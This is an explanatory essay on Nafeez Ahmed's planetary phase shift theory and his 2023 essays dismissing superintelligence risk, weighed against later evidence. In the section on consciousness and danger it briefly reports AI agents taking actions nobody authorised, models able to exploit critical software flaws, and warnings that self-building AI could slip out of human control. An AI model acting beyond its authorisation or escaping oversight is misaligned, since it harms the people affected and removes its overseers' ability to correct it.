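# Nafeez Ahmed's Age of Transformation essays on AI and the planetary phase shift

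## What is Age of Transformation, and what does Ahmed mean by a planetary phase shift?

Age of Transformation is a newsletter about the decline of industrial civilisation and what might come after it. Its founder, Nafeez Ahmed, is a British investigative journalist and systems theorist. He argues that climate change, costly energy, financial crashes and political extremism are all part of one process, which he calls the planetary phase shift. In his view, the fossil-fuelled order is breaking down and making room for a different kind of civilisation. He sees artificial intelligence (AI) as one of several new technologies that could help that civilisation emerge or make the breakdown worse.

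Ahmed built the theory over about fifteen years. In *A User's Guide to the Crisis of Civilization*, finished in 2010, he argued that climate change, energy depletion, food insecurity, economic instability, terrorism and militarisation all stem from the way the global economy works. *Failing States, Collapsing Systems* (2017), which came out of a fellowship at Anglia Ruskin University, linked outbreaks of political violence to the end of cheap fossil fuels. He also worked at RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts how fast new technologies displace old ones, where he was research editor of a report on climate change and wrote another on German energy policy. The two books are mostly about depletion and breakdown, while his later work gives as much space to cheap solar power, electric vehicles and other technologies that might form the next system.

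Ahmed joined the two halves in a peer-reviewed paper that *Foresight*, a futures studies journal, released in November 2024, as he recounts in *The Planetary Phase Shift*. By then he had presented the research at the United Nations headquarters in New York, according to the Club of Rome's *Will authoritarianism derail the shift to a postmaterialist civilisation?* The Club is an international group that studies the limits of economic growth, and Ahmed is a member. Much of the detail below comes from *‘Global Phase Shift’ as a New Systems Framework for Collective Intelligence*, the draft he put online while the paper was under review. "Global phase shift" was his earlier name for the planetary phase shift.

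Ahmed now runs the newsletter with Divyesh Desai, who used to head the low-carbon fuels division at Shell Asia. In *Age of Transformation Evolves*, Ahmed and Desai promise to focus more on what the transition means for investment and policy. They market Age of Transformation to investors, policymakers, journalists and activists, and offer a free weekly edition and paid reports.

Ahmed built the newsletter on Ghost, an open-source publishing platform, though people often mistakenly call it a Substack. He explains this in *Something is ending. Something better is beginning*, his 2026 announcement that the newsletter would become Phase Shift, also the title of his forthcoming book, and move to Beehiiv, a service with better tools for finding new readers. *Be first to the future*, a page in Ghost's directory, lists him as the newsletter's creator.

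### The four stages of the adaptive cycle

The theory is based on the adaptive cycle, a model that the ecologist C. S. Holling drew from studies of forests, predators and prey, and animal populations. A forest that burns and regrows illustrates its four stages. In the growth stage, trees colonise a clearing and spread quickly, using whatever light, water and soil they find. In the conservation stage, growth slows as the forest becomes dense, tightly connected and efficient, but it also becomes fitted to a narrow range of conditions. In the release stage, a fire can burn structures that stood for centuries in a week, freeing the energy and nutrients locked up in them. In the reorganisation stage, new combinations of species take hold on the burnt ground and feed on what remains of the old forest, and a new stage of growth may follow.

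Growth and conservation form the slow, fairly predictable "front loop". Release and reorganisation form the "back loop", when change is fastest and the outcome is hardest to foresee. Cycles also sit inside one another, which ecologists call panarchy. In *The Planetary Phase Shift Framework*, Ahmed uses panarchy to connect places of very different sizes: the collapse of one country can send refugees across a continent, and a local experiment in farming or energy can grow into something larger.

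Other scholars, including archaeologists of the Maya and of prehistoric Europe, had already applied the cycle to human societies. Stephanie Wakefield had suggested that the whole planet might now be in a back loop, using the model as a heuristic for thinking about the present. Ahmed goes further and tries to date each stage for industrial civilisation from historical and economic data.

His growth stage starts around the fifteenth century, with printing and then the European colonisation of the Americas, and accelerates with the Industrial Revolution. He identifies this stage by steep rises in fossil fuel use, population, food production and material consumption. The conservation stage follows after 1945. He treats the decades up to the 1970s as the approach to a peak, which he places between the 1970s and 2000. He cites Francis Fukuyama's thesis that liberal democracy and capitalism were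 the end point of history as evidence of how permanent the arrangement seemed to people living in it.

Ahmed dates the start of release to around 2000. He argues that earlier crises stayed within a region or a sector, whereas from the 2000s onward financial, environmental, energy and food crises overlapped across the world. Reorganisation has no clear starting date because he sees it beginning during release, wherever new technologies spread and people try out new institutions.

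Ahmed warns against treating the stages as rigid boxes, and he is inconsistent about which stage we are in now. In the 2024 draft, he describes civilisation as already moving rapidly from release into reorganisation. In his later synthesis, he places it in the release stage, with reorganisation visible only "in pockets", but elsewhere in the same essay he places it in late conservation and just entering release.

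### What freezing water adds

The adaptive cycle gives an order of events but does little to explain why a stage should end abruptly. For this, Ahmed borrows the idea of a phase transition from physics. A phase transition is a sharp change in how a system is organised, in response to a change in outside conditions. In Ahmed's example, cooling water stays liquid rather than gradually becoming more solid, until it reaches a threshold and turns into ice, which has different properties and follows different rules.

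On Ahmed's account, feedback keeps a complex system in its present state by pushing it back after a disturbance. After a recession, for example, governments borrow and spend, industry burns more fuel, and growth returns. This works for a long time. But if each recovery adds debt and uses up more of the resources the next one depends on, the feedback that kept the system stable also weakens its ability to recover. Eventually the feedback cannot absorb a shock, and the system tips into a different state.

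A system close to such a tipping point takes longer to recover from each disturbance, a warning sign that physicists and ecologists call critical slowing down. Ahmed cites Rye and Jackson (2020), who found this pattern in a century of British economic data.

Ahmed also draws his definition of a planetary phase shift from physics. A civilisation contains many smaller systems, and each can go through its own transition, as when electric vehicles replace petrol ones or an ecosystem crosses a climate threshold. If all the main subsystems go through transitions at once, the rules of the larger system change too, and he calls this combined change the planetary phase shift.

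Water predictably freezes at zero degrees, but Ahmed says nobody can know what industrial civilisation will become, because that depends on choices people have yet to make. He is also unsure how long the change will take. In the draft he refers to the next two decades, but in the later synthesis he leaves open whether it will take decades or a century, and notes that the transformation of the western Roman Empire took 300 years.

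### The loop between environment and society

The 2017 book explains how environmental damage and political breakdown worsen each other. Ahmed uses "Earth System Disruption" to mean climate change, energy decline and shortages of food and water, and "Human System Destabilisation" to mean economic collapse, unrest, mass migration and war. Disruption weakens the state and brings on destabilisation. Governments then respond by deploying soldiers and police, or by pumping more oil to revive growth. These responses don't address the shortages, and some make them worse, so the disruption deepens and causes further destabilisation.

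Syria is his best-known case. From 2006 to 2010 a severe drought, which climate change probably intensified, ruined harvests and drove rural families off the land. In the same years the country's conventional oil production was past its peak, so Bashar al-Assad's government had less export revenue just when it needed more. It handled the displacement badly, and in 2011 protests broke out. The United States, Russia and neighbouring powers intervened against insurgents or in support of one side. The war wrecked farmland, water systems and other infrastructure, which left the country less able to cope with the next drought. Ahmed argues that the climate played "at least an indirect role" in the war, alongside falling oil income and a repressive government.

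Ahmed interprets northern Nigeria in a similar way. Drought, the drying of Lake Chad and long-standing poverty brought farmers into conflict with herders and created an opportunity for the Islamist group Boko Haram, while the national budget rose and fell with the price of oil.

Because of this loop, Ahmed dislikes the word "polycrisis", which became popular as a name for several crises that occur together and worsen one another. He agrees that the crises interact, but objects that the word makes them sound like separate problems that happen to collide. He thinks they are symptoms of one crisis in how industrial civilisation gets its energy, creates wealth and distributes power. Governments could in principle solve separate crises one by one, for example with a climate policy and a banking reform, but if there is only one crisis, such reforms will at best delay the breakdown, and only a thorough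 redesign of the system would end the crisis. Ahmed still uses the word in Age of Transformation to introduce the theory to new readers.

### Energy return on investment

In Ahmed's account, energy is the main driver of this single crisis. The key quantity is energy return on investment (EROI), the energy a source delivers divided by the energy spent getting it. An oil field that yields twenty units of energy for each unit spent has an EROI of 20 and uses 5% of its own output. The share left for the rest of society is 1 − 1/EROI.

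Under that formula, a fall in EROI from 40 to 20 shrinks the surplus only from 97.5% to 95%, which hardly anyone would notice, but a fall from 4 to 2 shrinks it from 75% to 50%. A society can therefore lose most of its original EROI with little effect and then get into serious trouble quickly.

According to Ahmed, the combined EROI of oil, gas and coal peaked around the 1960s and has since dropped by almost half. For oil, he relies on Delannoy and colleagues (2021), who project that the industry will consume about 25% of the energy it produces by 2030 and about 50% by 2050. Those shares correspond to EROIs of 4 and 2, which are on the steep part of the curve. He thinks high prices have hidden the decline so far, because they raise oil companies' profits even as each barrel takes more energy to produce.

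In Ahmed's account, firms and governments in a capitalist economy depend on growth, and growth depends on surplus energy. As the surplus shrank, growth in the rich countries slowed from the 1970s, and they made up for it with debt. He argues that this led to the 2008 financial crash, as conventional oil production levelled off, oil became expensive, inflation rose, and borrowers defaulted. In a state that depends on oil exports, as Syria's did, the same pressure falls directly on the budget. Ahmed also draws on Joseph Tainter's theory that societies collapse when they can no longer supply the energy and resources that their complexity requires.

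Ahmed attributes the breakdown to falling EROI. He hopes for a replacement based on solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, whose costs have fallen steeply and which he expects to give a better energy return than the fuels they displace.

### The production system and the organising system

A civilisation needs more than new technology. Ahmed divides society into two parts, a distinction he takes from *Rethinking Humanity* (2020), a RethinkX report by James Arbib and Tony Seba. The production system meets a society's material needs through energy, transport, food, materials and information. The organising system is how people govern that production, including political institutions, economic rules, beliefs and values. In Ahmed's account, the production system of the late twentieth century ran on centrally controlled fossil fuels, combustion engines, industrial farming, global manufacturing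 and mass media. The matching organising system included neoliberal capitalism, consumer culture, liberal democracy, the United Nations and NATO.

Technology and institutions develop together, and trouble starts when one changes much faster than the other. For example, a power grid built around a few large fuel-burning plants suits large utilities and central control. Solar panels and batteries can belong to households and towns, and the panels sometimes produce more power than people need. Ahmed thinks a society that keeps the old ownership and pricing rules will waste much of what the new equipment can do. In his view, a new technology never simply replaces an old one, because it changes the rules of its sector and so calls for different institutions.

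Ahmed does not accept all of the RethinkX account. He faults Arbib and Seba for leaving European empire out of their history of industrialisation, which the slave trade and colonial textiles helped to pay for. He also notes that Seba's 2014 forecast of 20 million solar installations in the United States by 2022 was far too high. The actual number was 3.6 million, and Ahmed attributes the gap to political and social barriers, that is, to the organising system.

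AI enters Ahmed's scheme through the fifth sector, information. In *AI and the Global Phase-Shift*, he counts AI as the fifth great information disruption in history, after writing, printing, the computer and the internet. Information is unusual among the five sectors because a society produces it, like food or steel, and also uses it to govern. Voters, officials and managers all base their decisions on what they know, so a change in how people handle information affects the organising system more directly than a change in how they make steel. Ahmed already sees a problem there, because people have more information than ever but agree less about what is going on. In his terms, they lack collective intelligence, a society's capacity to understand its situation and make good decisions together.

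### What Ahmed has written about AI

His writing on AI is a small part of his output, and most of the argument is in two essays from 2023.

- *AI doomers are wrong. The 'existential threat' is about who controls information* is Ahmed's case against the fear of superintelligence. He refers in it to a remark that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made at MIT in April 2023, so the essay dates from that month or later.
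- *AI and the Global Phase-Shift* is the sequel that he promised at the end of the first essay. It places AI within the framework and forecasts its effects on the economy. Ahmed's own bibliography dates it to 2023, without a month.
- The 2024 draft of the *Foresight* paper has a few paragraphs on AI. They repeat the idea of a fifth disruption and add that rapid progress in AI can last only if a post-carbon energy system supplies it with surplus electricity.
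- In June 2025 Ahmed started a weekly survey of world events, which he presented in *Introducing the Planetary Intelligence Bulletin*. A war in the Middle East and its effect on oil prices led the first issue, *The War That Signals the Coming End of Petropower*. AI reached the headline of a later one, *When Systems Crack*, through China's attempt to set global norms for the technology.
- The 2026 announcement of the name Phase Shift lists "how to navigate the rise of AI" among the subjects to come.

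As late as February 2026, the AI section of Age of Transformation held only the two essays of 2023.

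## Why does Ahmed think superintelligence is the wrong thing to fear?

Ahmed wrote *AI doomers are wrong* in 2023, in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4, when Elon Musk and other technologists were calling for a pause on anything stronger. He set out to refute the prediction that computing power will grow exponentially until someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks. According to this prediction, the AGI will then improve itself repeatedly until it becomes a superintelligence, which far exceeds human ability and which nobody can control. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who looks forward to most of this, extrapolated the growth in computing power and dated the "singularity", the point after which technology irreversibly transforms human life, to around 2045. Ahmed accepts that many technologies improve exponentially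 for a while, but he says the growth always slows eventually and a replacement isn't always ready when it does.

His argument runs as follows:

1. Language models only generalise from data. They predict words from patterns in human writing, so they cannot produce fundamentally new knowledge.
2. Human thought depends on abduction, the ability to come up with a hypothesis that explains what we observe, and nobody knows how to build that.
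3. Enlarging the models was already bringing diminishing returns, so the method behind ChatGPT would stall.
4. Human intelligence is spread across the tools and culture of a whole civilisation, so no single machine can run away with it by upgrading its own "brain".
5. Superintelligence is therefore not a realistic prospect.
6. The existential danger lies in governments and companies that use AI to manipulate information while ecological, energy and economic crises converge.

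### Can a system that learns from data think of something new?

Suppose a doctor has seen a hundred patients with a certain fever recover within a week, and expects the next one to recover too. The doctor is using induction, or generalising from examples. It would be abduction if the doctor noticed that this month's patients all live on one street and guessed that the well there is contaminated, even though there is nothing about a well in the patients' records.

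Ahmed takes this part of the argument from *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) by Erik J. Larson, a machine learning engineer. Larson argued that people can pick a few plausible hypotheses out of an effectively infinite number, but nobody can program a machine to do this because nobody has a theory of how people do it. He held that machine learning performs only induction, and that adding logical rules doesn't give it this ability.

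This describes how a model learns, but Ahmed draws a conclusion about what the model can do after training. Training does consist of adjusting billions of numbers until the model predicts text better, but predicting well can require more than matching patterns. For example, working out who committed the crime helps in predicting the last chapter of a detective story. The lack of a theory of abduction is also a weaker obstacle than it sounds, because natural selection produced brains that perform abduction without any theory of it.

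Larson has since softened his position somewhat. In *After AI*, a 2026 newsletter post, he writes that Anthropic's AI answered the hard language questions he had presented in his book as notorious challenges. He says Anthropic also used the book as training material (he is part of a class action over it), so the training data may have included his discussion of the questions as well. Still, he had called abduction "central and irreplaceable" for understanding language in the book, so if a model can now answer his questions, either it does something like abduction or the questions never needed it. Larson still thinks that human intelligence doesn't work like a frontier model and that recent progress has revealed nothing about the origins of human intelligence. That may well be right, but it is a point about how minds work and doesn't limit what machines can do.

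Newer evidence also supports Ahmed's view. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) introduces Elenchos, a test of whether models can infer the hidden hypothesis behind observed behaviour. Broadly, the paper finds that models can detect signs of the hypothesis but can't identify it.

The claim about new knowledge fails in mathematics, though Ahmed could hardly have guessed this from the test scores in 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) records that the model scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, an American school mathematics contest. That put it in roughly the bottom tenth of entrants and below its predecessor, which had scored 36.

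In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. The conjecture says that when points are placed on a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In November, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

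These results were new, so no training text contained them. Ahmed did qualify his claim, writing that this kind of AI cannot "in itself" generate new knowledge, and people still do much of the work. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), human researchers set the agenda, supply the first strategies and interpret the results. But a mathematician who settles someone else's conjecture with a colleague's advice still discovers something.

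Squishy Computer's *LLMs for theory-building* describes models as making a great many blind guesses and checking each one, which "sort of brute-forces" abduction. A person might need a good hunch because they can pursue only three ideas in a month, but a model that can try a thousand can work from much less reliable hunches if it can quickly tell the good guesses from the bad, as it can in mathematics. Ahmed's examples of human creativity, which he takes from the researcher Ben Chugg, include explaining mountains by continental drift and disease by germs. Checking those explanations took decades of fieldwork and experiment. VentureBeat's list of November's results also includes a framework for quantising gravity, but it is only a candidate, since no proof checker can establish whether nature follows it. So Larson's argument may still describe a real difficulty in the sciences that depend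 on slow experiments, but it no longer supports a general claim that models can't find anything new.

### Had scaling run out in 2023?

Ahmed relied on two sources for this premise and misread both to some degree. The first was a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman at MIT in April 2023: "I think we're at the end of the era" of giant models. Ahmed took it to mean that the research behind ChatGPT had peaked. Futurism's *We are not here to jerk ourselves off about parameter count* also presented it as a caution that the age of simply scaling up might be over.

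Altman made the narrower point that models should be judged by their capability instead of their parameter count, the number of adjustable values inside them (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*). He would welcome smaller models, or several small ones working together, if they could do more. The Decoder's *Large language models* reports that he compared the parameter race to the race for higher chip clock speeds in the 1990s and 2000s. Phone chips today are far more powerful than those processors, though hardly anyone asks about their clock speed. Altman also said parameter counts might keep growing.

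Altman was right about model size for a while. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates that GPT-4o, a later and better model, was about an eighth the size of GPT-4, though the estimate could be off by a factor of two. Ahmed also quoted Altman's next sentence, "We'll make them better in other ways", but mistook this forecast of further progress for an admission of defeat.

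Ahmed made a similar mistake about GPT-5. He wrote that OpenAI was not working on a fifth generation because of diminishing returns. Altman had denied that OpenAI was training GPT-5 in his answer to the open letter, an early version of which claimed that it was. His full reply, in Gizmodo, was "We are not, and won't for some time." GPT-5 came out in 2025, and GPT-6 was in use by September 2026.

Ahmed's second source was the GPT-4 report itself, which he cites for the finding of diminishing returns. What OpenAI describes in its section on scaling is predictability. The researchers fitted a formula to much smaller models:

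L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and C is the computing power used for training. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls towards a minimum of c as C grows. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss early in its training run, using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

In one sense, a curve like this always has diminishing returns. If b were −0.1, for example, halving the part of the loss above the floor would take about a thousand times (2^10) as much computing power. But this was also true of the models before GPT-4, and a small drop in loss can accompany a large change in what a model can do. GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth on a simulated bar exam, and GPT-4 scored in the top tenth.

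Ahmed was partly right. After GPT-4, companies kept enlarging pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, but they got less improvement for their money. Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* describes how they turned instead to post-training, which refines a pretrained model. When GPT-5 arrived, the University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5 has AI just plateaued* noted that GPT-5's main novelty seemed to be a router that decides which model should answer a question and how much effort to use.

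Ahmed was wrong to think that trouble with one method would limit the technology. The research group METR measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman reports in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* that METR's figure rose from 4 minutes in 2023 to 12 hours in early 2026, a 180-fold increase. Altman now calls betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. In the same talk, he concedes that the models still seem much worse than people at very long tasks requiring good judgement.

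### Can one machine run away with intelligence?

The premise about civilisation comes from François Chollet, who was an AI researcher at Google. Chollet pointed to feral children, who grow up outside human culture and never develop ordinary human intelligence even though their brains are normal. He concluded that a brain is only one component of a larger system, so improving it alone would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole line to produce more. In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello quotes Chollet's summary that our environment, not our brain, is currently the bottleneck. Civilisation has been improving its own tools for a very long time, and Chollet saw no reason why better brains should make that improvement explosive.

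Ahmed goes further and concludes that AGI is a "fantasy". But Chollet's argument is mainly about how fast a machine could improve. If human intelligence lies largely in our books, software and laboratories, a machine with access to them can use them too. Unlike a feral child, a model trained on much of the internet and able to run programs has some of that access.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, published an early answer to Chollet, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had mocked the belief that intelligence confers "almost supernatural" power over one's surroundings. MIRI replied that humans do have such power from a chimpanzee's point of view. It also noted that programs had recently become very good at the board game Go, very quickly, without redesigning themselves. AI could therefore get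 far ahead of people in some field without the runaway self-improvement that Chollet argued against.

Chollet himself now works on building AGI, as the title of Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026) shows. He is best known for ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that test whether a system can solve problems unlike those it has seen. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog, he says that a system that passes the first and simplest version shows some real ability to adapt, beyond memorised skill. He still criticises reliance on scale, and says in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". His views therefore still support Ahmed's doubts about the method of 2023, but not the conclusion that the goal of AGI makes no sense.

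Naam (2026), who is very optimistic about technology, makes the best current case against a runaway loop in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He agrees that AI already helps to improve AI, but the loop sustains itself only if each improvement leads to another at least as large. If each gain led to another only one fifth as large, for example, the total would come to 1.25 times the original gain and the process would die out. Naam estimates that today's loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, partly because progress becomes harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

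Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argues that the more computing power and AI agents a lab puts into a problem, the more effort it loses to friction and repetition. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* takes the risk more seriously, warning that if AI systems can fully build their own successors, people may be more likely to lose control of them.

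Chollet's conclusion about runaway intelligence has therefore held up better than the rest of Ahmed's case. But it is only partly reassuring, because Naam expects AI to progress incredibly rapidly by the standards of almost any other technology, even without an intelligence explosion.

### Consciousness, ability and danger

Ahmed's essay conflates the questions of whether AI is conscious, whether it can match human ability, and whether it can be dangerous. He writes that there is little reason to think AI is on the way to "surpassing human intelligence wholesale and developing sentience", as if the two went together, and immediately adds that the idea of an existential risk has little basis in AI as it exists.

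Ahmed cites the philosopher David Chalmers's "hard problem" as a reason to doubt that computers could reproduce human intelligence. The problem is to explain why physical processes in the brain come with any inner experience. Chalmers argues that this question would remain even after scientists had explained everything the mind does, including how it perceives, reports and controls behaviour. If so, a machine might do all those things and we could still wonder whether it felt anything. The hard problem therefore gives Ahmed a reason to be cautious about claims of sentience, but no reason to expect machines to stay less able than people.

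Danger depends even less on consciousness. In 2026 OpenAI published cases of misbehaviour by its own agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves through software. When an agent does something nobody authorised, its makers need to know what it had access to, what its training rewarded and whether anyone was watching. They can find this out without knowing whether the agent has experiences, and the people it harmed are no better off if it has none. Ahmed's account of the risks also leaves out such cases, because it always has a company or government misusing the tool, and an agent can cause harm that its owner never wanted.

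A system can also be dangerous while falling short of people in many respects. Bregman reports that the British government's AI Security Institute assessed two models in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that both could find and exploit critical weaknesses in computer systems. He also reports that David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist hired by an AI company to test a chatbot, was shaken when it explained how to make a pathogen resist known treatments. These cases show that Ahmed can't rule out AI wiping out humanity just because it isn't sentient, though neither shows that it will. His own alternative relies on the same distinction between sentience and danger, since he thinks AI without any understanding could help to bring down a civilisation.

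### Who controls the information?

Ahmed thinks the real existential risk is that AI will distort what he calls our collective information architectures, the means by which people make sense of the world and act in it. A society facing several crises at once needs to understand them. If the people who run AI systems use them to spread falsehoods or entrench destructive ideologies, that society will respond badly, which may determine whether it collapses or renews itself. He supports this with Chollet's warning about the "highly scalable manipulation of human behaviour". Chollet developed the concern, largely with social media in mind, in *What worries me about AI*, which *Algorithms at your service, not you at theirs* summarises. A social network tracks what its users do and controls what they see, so it can learn by trial and error which posts will change their behaviour.

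Control over the technology is the easiest part of this to measure. Bregman puts the United States' share of the world's computing power at 74%, China's at 14% and Europe's at less than 7%. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, cites a figure of 90% for four companies. These figures measure different things, but both suggest that there are very few owners. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes how OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI's main funder, had no formal control over the board, but it offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. Altman came back, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left. In 2026 Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for general release and gave it only to a small group of cyber-defenders. Bregman thinks this was a good decision but points out that no regulator was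 involved.

This is evidence that a few companies have the means to do what Ahmed fears. It doesn't show that they are manipulating whole populations, let alone that manipulation on that scale would bring down a civilisation. Ahmed asserts in the essay that it would, without estimating how likely that is. He is stricter with the other side, whose forecasts he rejects for lack of data.

O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, still takes much the same position as Ahmed did in 2023. He argues that talk of superintelligence serves the companies that build AI, because it lets them pose as humanity's guardians and distracts from people such as the warehouse workers whose movements algorithms already track. He may be right about who benefits, but a company can profit from a true warning, so we can't tell from the companies' motives whether the danger exists.

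El Louadi, of the University of Tunis, tries to settle the question with data. Writing in November 2025, he found no case of AI that kept improving itself without human direction, and called the existential-risk thesis a distraction from surveillance and concentrated power. One of his main pieces of evidence is that between 2020 and 2025, annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. That comparison is weaker than it looks because GPT-4 had already scored 86.4% on the test in early 2023, so no later model could gain more than 13.6 points. He also wrote before the mathematical results of 2026.

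Bregman, who is on the left himself, thinks this kind of scepticism has become a form of denial. He compares it to the way climate deniers kept changing their position. Critics first said that language models only imitate, then that they would never reason, then that no serious business used them, and then that the whole industry was a bubble. Ahmed made a version of the first claim in 2023, when he described chatbots as systems that reflect human ideas back at us. The later claims don't fit him, because he expected AI to transform the economy from the start. Bregman's case relies partly on forecasts from people who sell AI. He quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's 60% chance that AI will be building more powerful AI by itself by 2028, and answers the objection that Clark has a commercial interest by saying that independent academics have also moved their estimated dates closer.

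Yet for Bregman, as for Ahmed, the "deepest risk of all" is power. Bregman borrows the term "intelligence curse" from Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. Rulers who live off oil don't need their citizens' taxes, so they have little reason to listen to them. Similarly, the owners of sufficiently capable AI might not need people as workers or soldiers. This could only happen if AI can do what people do, which Ahmed denied it ever would. A government whose AI merely echoed its training text could flood the internet with propaganda, but it would still need human officials to run the country and human soldiers to defend it. Ahmed's warning about who controls AI is therefore much more serious if he underestimated what AI can do.

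## How does Ahmed expect AI to change the economy?

After discussing who controls AI in his essay on superintelligence, Ahmed considers the effects of cheap AI in the sequel. As AI gets cheaper, he expects it to spread into transport, food, energy and manufacturing, and into manual work by the late 2030s. His argument begins in the distant past, with the first of his five information disruptions.

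| Disruption | Period | What Ahmed thinks it made possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing | Around 3500 BCE | Sumerians recorded farming methods and ran cities of tens of thousands of people |
| Printing | 1400s | Books became ten times cheaper, and church and state lost their monopoly on ideas, which led to the Reformation and the Scientific Revolution |
| Digital computer | From 1945 | Mass education spread across the world, and computing power transformed the other sectors |
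| Internet | Late twentieth century | Almost anyone could broadcast to thousands or millions of people |
| AI | Now | Ordinary people get cheap access to abilities that used to belong to specialists |

Ahmed's more convincing explanation for the growth in primary schooling is that industrial economies needed educated workers. He also links it to the computer, noting that the number of pupils rose by 500 million between 1945 and 1975 and that the first multipurpose computer dates from 1945. But hardly any of those pupils ever saw a computer, so the matching dates prove little.

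### What did the Santa Fe study find?

The idea that information technology limits the size of a civilisation comes from a study by the Santa Fe Institute, an American research centre for complex systems. As Ahmed describes it, the study covered more than 400 societies over 10,000 years and found that growing civilisations hit an "information bottleneck". Those that failed to develop something like writing or money stopped growing, then regressed or collapsed.

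*Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020) actually analysed 285 societies from 30 regions, ranging from villages to empires. Some appear in several centuries, which gives 414 data points. The larger number comes from a Washington State University press release, *Information tech played key role in ancient civilization growth*, which uses it for the whole of Seshat, the historical database the study used.

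An earlier team had boiled 51 variables in Seshat down to nine measures. Some are about size, such as population and territory, and others are about handling information, such as writing and money. Shin and colleagues used two weighted sums of the nine:

- The first principal component (PC1) captures 77% of the variation between societies. All nine measures raise it, so it works roughly as a score for overall complexity.
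- The second (PC2) captures only 6%. Writing, money and texts raise it, while territory and population lower it. PC2 therefore goes up when a society's information systems develop faster than its size.

As PC1 rose, average PC2 fell until PC1 reached about −2.5, rose until PC1 reached about −0.5, and then fell again. It would have stayed flat if size and information had always grown in step. Shin and colleagues conclude that societies first grew in size, then mainly improved their information systems, and then grew in size again. They call the two turning points the Scale Threshold and the Information Threshold. Japan's Kansai region, for example, was near the Information Threshold around 400 CE and well past it by 600, when it had a national treasury, a script modelled on China's and a formal law code.

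This supports the idea of a bottleneck, though not a rigid one. The Inca crossed the Information Threshold with very low scores for information processing, and Shin and colleagues describe both thresholds as porous. Ahmed also confuses the two thresholds when he writes that a few civilisations crossed the Scale Threshold through advances in information processing. In the study, societies reach that threshold by growing, and the big advances come afterwards. Nearly all the Old World regions in the sample, not just a few, went through the information stage.

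The study doesn't support his statement about collapse. Shin and colleagues say that Seshat is too small to tell whether some societies collapsed because their information systems never developed enough. In the press release, the archaeologist Tim Kohler, who co-wrote the study, says only that without such innovations further expansion "became very rare".

The data also stop before the industrial revolution, so it is a big step to apply them to the internet. Kohler treats the effect of modern computing on the size of societies as an open question in *Information drove development of early states* (2020). Ahmed himself says that today's bottleneck is of a different kind and that more information alone won't clear it. The study therefore gives him an analogy for the present, but no evidence that AI will get civilisation through a bottleneck or that civilisation would end if it didn't get through.

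### How do you forecast from a cost curve?

Ahmed makes his forecasts using the method of Tony Seba, co-founder of RethinkX. Investment, research and experience reinforce one another, so the cost of a new technology tends to fall by a similar percentage each year. Adoption follows an S-curve. It is slow at first, then very fast, then slow again as the market fills up. Seba's rule of thumb is that adoption accelerates once the new technology is ten times cheaper than the old one, which it then wipes out. If you know how fast the cost is falling, you can estimate when adoption will accelerate.

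Ahmed takes his figures for AI from ARK Invest, an investment firm that bets on new technologies. Fortune (2023) reports that many of ARK's dates rely on Wright's Law, a 1936 rule under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. ARK estimated that training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022, a fall of roughly 70% a year. If that continued for eight more years, the cost in 2030 would be:

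$450,000 × (1 − 0.7)⁸ ≈ $30

The arithmetic is right, but small changes in the rate make a large difference. With a 60% annual fall the answer is about $295, and with a 50% fall it is about $1,760. ARK was projecting eight years ahead from a two-year fall, and its starting point was an outsider's estimate. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) attributes that estimate to the cloud provider Lambda.

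More importantly, $30 is the price of repeating something AI could already do in 2020, while each year's best models have become more expensive to train. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimates that the cost of a final training run roughly tripled every year between 2009 and 2022. Spending has kept rising since. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, made $51.4 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure. A year earlier the figure was $24 billion.

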